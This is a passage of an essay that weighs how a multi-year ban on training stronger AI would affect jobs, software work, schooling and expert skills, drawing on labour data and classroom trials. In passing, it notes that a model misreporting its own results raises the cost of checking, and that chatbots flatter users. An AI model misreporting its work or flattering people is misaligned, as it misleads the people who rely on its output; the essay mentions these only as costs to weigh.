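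The average project in the Remote Labor Index represents about 25 hours of work. AI has a 15.8% chance of success, so it is worth trying only if checking the result takes less than four hours. On the Rails tasks, where 92% of attempts succeeded, AI would be worth trying even if checking took almost as long as doing the work by hand. This calculation slightly understates AI's usefulness, because people can often repair a bad attempt.

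A ban would hold p roughly steady for a given task, but c could keep falling as companies write clearer instructions, build automatic tests and learn which mistakes a particular model tends to make. A model that misreports its own results raises c, because someone has to check what it says as well as what it made.

### What the job figures show

If AI were already replacing many workers, employment figures might show it. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

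The 1.5 million is the difference between the actual number of jobs and a projection, so it depends on how closely jobs would have followed the old trend. It does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates or of companies hiring too many people during the pandemic. The decline also began a month after GPT-4 came out, when AI could do hardly anyone's job. The institute names AI only as a possible cause.

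*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses American payroll records and isolates the effect of AI somewhat better. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. The paper controls for shocks that hit a whole company, so a few struggling employers can't explain the result, though earlier over-hiring of junior programmers in particular still might. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. It covers 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were much use.

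Productivity figures do not show whether AI has taken over the work of 1.5 million jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. But 1.5 million jobs are only about 1% of the American total. If AI had taken over all of that work since April 2023, it would have added roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, too little to distinguish from normal variation.

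There is fairly good evidence that AI has had some effect on young workers, but only weak evidence that it explains most of the missing jobs. Even under a ban, an occupation could shrink without anyone losing a job, because employers could stop replacing people who leave.

### Ten years of software development

Software development is worth examining in more detail because AI already does so much of it. The example here is a hypothetical company whose developers make prescription software for clinics, during a ban that lasts from now until 2036. The table starts with 100 hours of work as the company would have done it before AI. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the job might change.

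| Work | Hours before AI | Hours in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing code | 40 | 4 |
| Finding and fixing faults | 20 | 6 |
| Working out what clinics need | 25 | 22 |
| Reviewing changes and answering for them | 15 | 23 |
| Keeping the AI's instructions and tests up to date | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 65 |

AI would take over writing code first, since the models can already do most of it. It would take over finding faults more slowly, as the company built better tests.

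People would still do most of the work of finding out what clinics need. If a clinic asks for a faster way to renew prescriptions, a developer may have to find out whether a step that seems pointless can be removed or whether a pharmacist relies on it. Present models are bad at this. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

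Code review would take longer because there would be more code, and because a person has to be responsible for it. If the software sends a patient the wrong dose, the patient can sue the company but not the model. Clinics that use the software would probably also want a person they know to explain what went wrong.

Liability might protect fewer jobs as the decade went on. Companies now replace their models every few months, so a record of how often one fails soon goes out of date. If models were frozen, insurers and regulators would have ten years of experience with the same system. They could work out where people could safely stop checking its work, so a ban might help AI spread into professions that are now cautious about using it.

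The new work would come from the models becoming outdated. A model from 2026 has no information about a drug that regulators approve in 2031, or about a change to prescribing law, until somebody supplies it. Developers would have to write these changes down, test whether the AI applied them properly, and investigate when it didn't. They would also have to defend the software against criminals using the same models.

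On these numbers, a team of ten would shrink to six or seven if clinics wanted the same amount of software. If demand grew by about 4.4% a year, the company would still need all ten. Cheaper software usually increases demand, though nobody can say by how much.

A family doctor would probably keep more of the job, because someone has to examine the patient. In the robot benchmark that Laurente-Ticong describes, none of the nine leading models controlling a simulated humanoid got any laundry into a washing machine. In a separate test, seven broke a dish despite having information that it was fragile. But physical work would be safe from automation only under a broad ban. The MIRI draft exempts AI made for particular uses, so companies could keep improving robots while chatbots stayed the same.

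### Who would be in the driving seat

The tests above suggest that people still have a considerable advantage in judgement, and a ban would preserve it. For the most part, people would still choose the research questions, decide what software is for and notice when an impressive result is wrong. To that extent, Hamilton and colleagues were right, even about AI much stronger than they had in mind.

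But being better than AI at something does not give people the power to decide how spare time is used. With or without a ban, the software company's owners would choose whether to turn the 35 spare hours into more products, a shorter working week or fewer staff, though employment law and unions might give the developers some say.

The law could also put people in charge in name only. Suppose it required a pharmacist to approve every prescription renewal an AI proposed. An employer could give one pharmacist 240 renewals in an eight-hour day, or two minutes each, and she would probably approve nearly all of them. Hamilton and colleagues feared that people would be "in the room" while AI made the decisions, but they expected this after 2035, with much better AI. Employers could create jobs like this with current models. Limiting the number of cases and protecting pharmacists who refuse would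 do more to prevent it than limiting AI training.

A ban could strengthen the companies that own the best models. Under the MIRI draft, no newcomer could legally train a rival to Fable 5.2 or Astra, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep their lead. Businesses that had reorganised around those models would have to accept the three companies' prices and terms or use weaker open-weight models. Governments could regulate prices or require the companies to license their models, but they would have to write that into the agreement or pass separate laws.

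## What education would be for during a ban

A pharmacist who can refuse a prescription renewal also needs to know when she should. Hamilton and colleagues base their case for schooling during a ban on this kind of need. It has four steps:

1. If AI stops improving, people go on making the important decisions.
2. Making them well takes advanced knowledge and skill, even with AI to help.
3. Students therefore still have a reason to learn.
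4. Schools can put guardrails around existing AI and use it to teach better.

The first step roughly holds for the AI of late 2026. The other steps are less certain, because today's models can do much more of what schools teach than the "GPT-4.5" the three had in mind.

### Why knowledge might keep its value

The claim that students would still have a reason to learn rests on human capital theory, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1964. It treats education as an investment. Students and governments pay for it now because it makes people more productive later, and employers pay productive people more. If training raises someone's pay by w a year for n years, and r is the interest rate, the training is worth

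w × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r

today. Suppose a year of training costs $30,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $2,500 a year. At 5% interest, it is worth about $43,000 if the skill stays useful for a 40-year career, but only $19,000 if AI makes the skill useless after ten years. The training pays for itself only if the skill lasts about 19 years.

A ban would give students the most reason to learn if they expected it to last. A three-year pause would hardly affect a teenager's choice of career. Under MIRI's moratorium, which could end in five years or in fifty, nobody could tell her how long her skills would be safe from AI.

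Some economists doubt that schools mainly teach skills. Bryan Caplan, whom Hamilton and colleagues cite, thinks a degree mostly shows employers that its holder was already clever and hard-working. If he is right, students would keep studying during a ban as long as employers trusted their grades, which they might not if AI had done the coursework.

Hamilton and colleagues also argue that people can't judge an AI's answer without knowledge they already hold in memory. Their example is the sentence "Bush filed a suit for piracy". It could mean that a former president submitted a lawsuit over copyright, or that a rock band put a pirate costume in a filing cabinet. Readers dismiss the second meaning at once because they know about presidents and lawsuits. They could ask an AI which meaning is right, but they would have to judge that answer too.

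Current models have no trouble with the sentence, so people now need to know much more to be useful checkers. The invented numbers below show how this could affect beginners and experts differently.

| | Mistakes in 100 answers | Caught after two years of training | Caught by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Stronger AI | 5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The stronger AI makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to spot. Experts are still valuable, and although two years of training is now of little use on its own, it is a necessary step toward becoming one.

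A ban would stop expertise from losing more of its value, but it would not restore the rewards for beginners, which were already shrinking in 2023. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, while the average test taker scored 521. Since then, students have had to learn much more before they can add anything to AI's work. Employers have also hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. If that continues, long training will be easier for students whose families can support them.

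Hamilton and colleagues had a "hunch" that AI would make experts more productive and stunt novices. They admitted they had no hard data, but researchers have since collected some.

### What beginners learn with AI

The best-known experiment was at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that gave hints but not answers, with guidance from their teachers. A third group had no AI.

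*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades by 48% and a tutor version raised them by 127%. On an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor version largely avoided this harm, but its users' advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

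A more recent trial had a better result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. The AI group scored higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, and they enjoyed the work more.

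Students who had asked the AI to explain things kept their gains, while the gains faded for those who had it write the essay. But the students chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University put both experiments in context in a review published in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers in their database, only 52 could credibly test cause and effect. The results differ widely:

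| Who took part | What the AI did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Guided pairs of pupils in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks | Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations |
| 6,997 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 | Gave hints and explanations on a mathematics website | No overall gain on a later test |
| 199 American college students | Gave answers and explanations at once, or hints first | Those who got answers at once scored higher |
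| 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England | Helped them study two texts, with or without taking notes | Those who used only AI understood and remembered least |
| 85 business students in Brazil | Helped them prepare a presentation | They scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, which is a lot for eight weeks. But Google helped run that trial on its own product, and pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The experiment with the 199 college students contradicts the simplest reading of the Turkish one, since the students who got the answers immediately did better. They also got explanations, which may matter more than whether an AI withholds the answer.

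Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems to help students more when they use it to understand something than when it produces their work, though neither use helps consistently. Most of the 52 papers have not been peer reviewed. Only 10 studied American schoolchildren or their teachers, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), and none shows whether gains last for years.

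A much larger study in China fits the same pattern. David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Wu Yanhui followed 27,000 pupils aged 12 to 18, about 80% of whom used AI. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* reports that after six months the users' homework scores had risen by 18%, and their average time on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. In exams they scored 20% below classmates who did not use AI. Most of that gap came from pupils who rushed their homework. AI users who worked as long as everyone else scored almost as well as non-users. Pupils chose whether to use AI, so differences in motivation could explain part of the gap.

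These findings expose a weakness in the 2023 argument, because students who have a reason to learn may still not learn. A student can want to know chemistry and still let a chatbot do her homework late at night, and she may not notice that she has learned less. The English pupils in the table preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more, even though those who relied on it alone learned least. A ban might mean that knowledge is still rewarded in ten years, but students could still use existing chatbots to do their homework.

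### Whether experts would keep their skills

Even people who have already learned a skill may lose some of it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The clinics then used the AI in some examinations but not in others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

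The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The study can't show that AI caused the decline. The two groups of patients differed somewhat. The researchers adjusted for this, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. Detection of the most dangerous adenomas did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of another colonoscopy study reassuring.

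During a ban, clinics could keep the AI they have, so the harm from losing unaided skill would depend on how often doctors used it. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. If doctors gain 8 points with AI and lose 6 without it, a clinic finds adenomas in more patients as long as it uses AI in at least 43% of examinations. But the doctors in those trials may already have lost some of their unaided skill, in which case the trials overstate the gain from AI. In the extreme case, if they had already lost all 6 points, the true gain would be only about 2 points, and the clinic would need to use AI in about 74% of examinations.

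Neither calculation covers doctors who train with AI from their first day and never learn to work without it. If AI kept improving, that gap in their training might matter less each year. Under a ban, the system would keep missing the same kinds of growth for decades, and patients would need doctors who could find them. Hospitals could protect that skill by having trainees do some examinations with the AI switched off and checking how well they did.

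### Four uses for a fixed AI in schools

Hamilton and colleagues hoped schools could make good use of the AI still available under a ban. They proposed locks against cheating, fact-checking apps, tools to reduce teachers' workload, and a personal tutor for every child. Companies already sell versions of most of these.

The locks would track what children were looking at and respond to any attempt to cheat with Socratic questions. ChatGPT now has a Study Mode that works partly like this. In one of the trials that Walker and colleagues review, of 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders, students who used Study Mode did better at argument and critical thinking than classmates who got feedback from each other or none at all. But a pupil who dislikes the questions can open another chatbot. Open-weight models would remain available during a ban, so no lock could cover every model, and a lock that watched a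 child's screen all evening would be quite intrusive.

Supervised exams are a simpler answer. In *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, a report for the teachers' federation Education International, Doucet (2026) argues that a finished essay is no longer good evidence of what a student knows. He recommends the University of Sydney's system, which combines secure tests taken without AI and open assignments in which students can use it. Teachers can also watch students work and ask them to explain their reasoning. This takes time and reasonably small classes, but it works whichever chatbot a student has at home. AI-detection software is a worse option, partly because it mislabels the writing of non-native English speakers as AI-generated more often than other people's.

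The fact-checking app would colour each passage of an article by how true it was, from undisputed fact to downright lie. None of the 52 studies in the Stanford review tested anything like it. AI can also produce false information. Doucet recounts that South Africa's government withdrew its national AI policy in April 2026 after investigators found that at least six of the policy's 67 academic references did not exist. A frozen model would also need a steady supply of new sources, or it would start marking recent events as false.

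Hamilton and colleagues want students to know enough to judge a machine's answers, but even an accurate app could work against this, because coloured text encourages students to accept the machine's judgement instead. A small experiment with 42 American undergraduates suggests that students should try a question themselves first. Those who had to answer before consulting AI rated it as less credible than did those who could use it freely. Teachers could ask students to mark the doubtful sentences first and then compare their marks with the app's.

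The evidence on teachers' workload is somewhat better. In a trial with 259 science teachers in England, those who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 31% less time preparing lessons, and the researchers found no loss of quality. The saving was useful but small, at 25 minutes a week. At an American university, teaching assistants with AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback on essays in the same time. Their students revised those essays better, but did not score significantly higher on a later test.

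A Turkish trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students had a worse outcome. Teachers used a chatbot mainly to produce materials, which they hardly edited. Their students lost motivation and confidence, although nobody had told them about the AI. Exam scores stayed the same on average but fell among students of the weaker teachers.

By contrast, Tutor CoPilot, an American tool that suggests what an expert might say next during a tutoring session, helped weaker tutors most. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, it helped more pupils master their lessons, with the largest gains among those whose tutors had the lowest ratings or least experience. The 2023 hunch about novices is therefore too simple, because AI can help beginners do better work when it offers expert guidance at the right moment. The trial does not show whether the tutors would have stayed better without the tool.

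Personal tutors have had both good and disappointing results, as in Sierra Leone and the American schools in the table. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a cautious version that Google tested with 165 pupils in five British schools. Human tutors read every message before the pupil saw it and approved the vast majority without changes. The pupils did at least as well as those who had only human tutors, and did better on new topics. The trial does not show what would have happened without these checks.

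Hamilton and colleagues also wanted the tutor to act as a "digital friend" that would arrange meetings with other children and give a shy child things to say. Few schools would accept this now. Doucet cites a survey in which a third of American teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, and a lawsuit that linked one such product to a teenager's suicide. The favourable studies in the Stanford review followed university students for a few weeks, so they provide very little evidence about ten-year-olds.

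A ban would make all of these tools easier to test, because researchers now often finish a study after its model has become obsolete. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, but a journal didn't publish the results until 2025. An MIT researcher whose article SoylentNews reposted expects good evidence on AI in schools to take a decade or more. During a ten-year ban, researchers could follow children who keep using the same AI from primary school to graduation.

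A ban may do less than it seems to keep research on AI in education useful. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT versions, perhaps because schoolwork rarely needs the abilities that newer versions add. Old results might therefore stay useful even without a ban. A ban also wouldn't necessarily keep a school's software the same, because the MIRI draft allows companies to retrain existing models within limits. Researchers would need the company to agree to keep one version available and unchanged.

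### What New York and Los Angeles restricted

Some school authorities have already restricted AI without waiting for the evidence. On 2 September 2026 New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, when they are about 13 or 14. The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026) reports that teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. High school students will get classes about AI twice a year, and some can use approved tools under supervision. The city also prohibits companion chatbots for every age group. Pupils in special education or learning English can get exceptions if they need the technology to follow lessons, according to Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026).

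Los Angeles went further by blocking generative AI on district devices for students of all ages. The block will last while officials write a policy during the school year. They are also preparing lessons on how AI works and why its answers can be wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *Another big AI ban hits US schools*. Both cities had banned ChatGPT within weeks of its release and started to relent within months, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

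These are pauses on the use of AI, which is almost the opposite of a ban on its development. They are reasonable for young children, mainly because so few good studies cover that age group. Meltzer reports in *AI tools might help teachers. Students?* that Susanna Loeb, one of the Stanford reviewers, advises districts to do without AI if they don't want to plan carefully for it.

But the Chinese pupils lost most by rushing their homework, and blocking AI on school devices does not stop a child from using it on a parent's phone. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, calls the New York policy a "knee-jerk reaction". He argues that richer children will learn to use AI at home while poorer ones miss out. That would be a serious disadvantage if early practice with AI turned out to matter, but less of one if AI mainly benefited students who already knew enough to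 question its answers.

New York says it will assess the policy, but it applied the moratorium to all its schools at once, so it will have no similar local schools for comparison. If the city lets AI back in, it could start with a random selection of schools. Comparing them with the rest after a year would give better evidence of how AI affects young children than exists now.

### Reasons to learn that do not depend on jobs

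The argument so far has mostly been about education as preparation for work. Hamilton and colleagues worry about what happens when work becomes a weaker reason to learn. If machines can do everything better, they write, mathematics and literature could become hobbies like archery or making chainmail. They expect appeals to learning for its own sake to persuade people only for a while.

Doucet thinks this gives too much weight to employment. He borrows three purposes for schools from the education theorist Gert Biesta: to give people knowledge and skills, to teach them to live with others, and to help them become independent people who take responsibility for what they do. AI tools for schools mostly serve the first purpose, and only part of it. Education International is a federation of education unions, so it has an interest in concluding that teachers are essential, but people can reject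 its view of staffing and still agree that children should learn to live together.

Preparing people for citizenship is the clearest purpose of education that doesn't depend on what employers will pay for. In a public school, children meet people with different backgrounds and opinions, and have to argue with them and then sit beside them the next day. Chatbots can imitate a debate, but many flatter their users, and a student who loses patience can close the window. Voters also need some history, science and statistics to judge whether a politician's claim is plausible.

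Understanding is another reason to learn. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called solving them only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. If a company gives mathematicians a correct proof, they still have to study it to understand why the theorem is true. Likewise, a pupil given correct homework answers still has to study them to understand the material. In China, good homework scores used to predict good exam results, but with AI, the pupils with the highest homework scores are more likely to do badly in exams.

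Mathematicians already love mathematics, but a bored 14-year-old may not care why a theorem is true. The argument from understanding gives adults a reason to offer mathematics to everyone, though it doesn't guarantee that children will want it or justify every part of the present curriculum. A school that took these aims seriously might spend more time on discussion, statistics and long books, and less on exercises meant mainly to prepare students for office work.

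Personal growth raises a similar problem of motivation. Doucet argues that children develop judgement and persistence by struggling with hard things, so an AI that removes the struggle can remove the benefit. He probably overstates this, because struggle can also waste time, as when a pupil spends an hour stuck on a badly worded question. The 199 college students learned more when the AI told them the answer and explained it. Good teachers decide which difficulties are worth keeping, and they have to know the pupil to do it well.

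A ban would add another reason for education, because the public might have to help decide when to end it. If the ban lasted decades, many of the people deciding would be today's children. A child who started school in New York in 2026 at age five could vote in 2039. She might have to decide whether a 2% chance of catastrophe was acceptable in return for cures for most diseases, and whether the experts who gave her that figure had any good way of knowing it.

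Governments would also need new inspectors and safety researchers, who take many years to train. Many would use AI every day, and they should. But if they had never learned to work without it, they would have to rely on existing AI and the companies that sell it when deciding whether stronger AI was safe to build. That is a good reason to make students do some of their work unaided, even when AI could do it faster.
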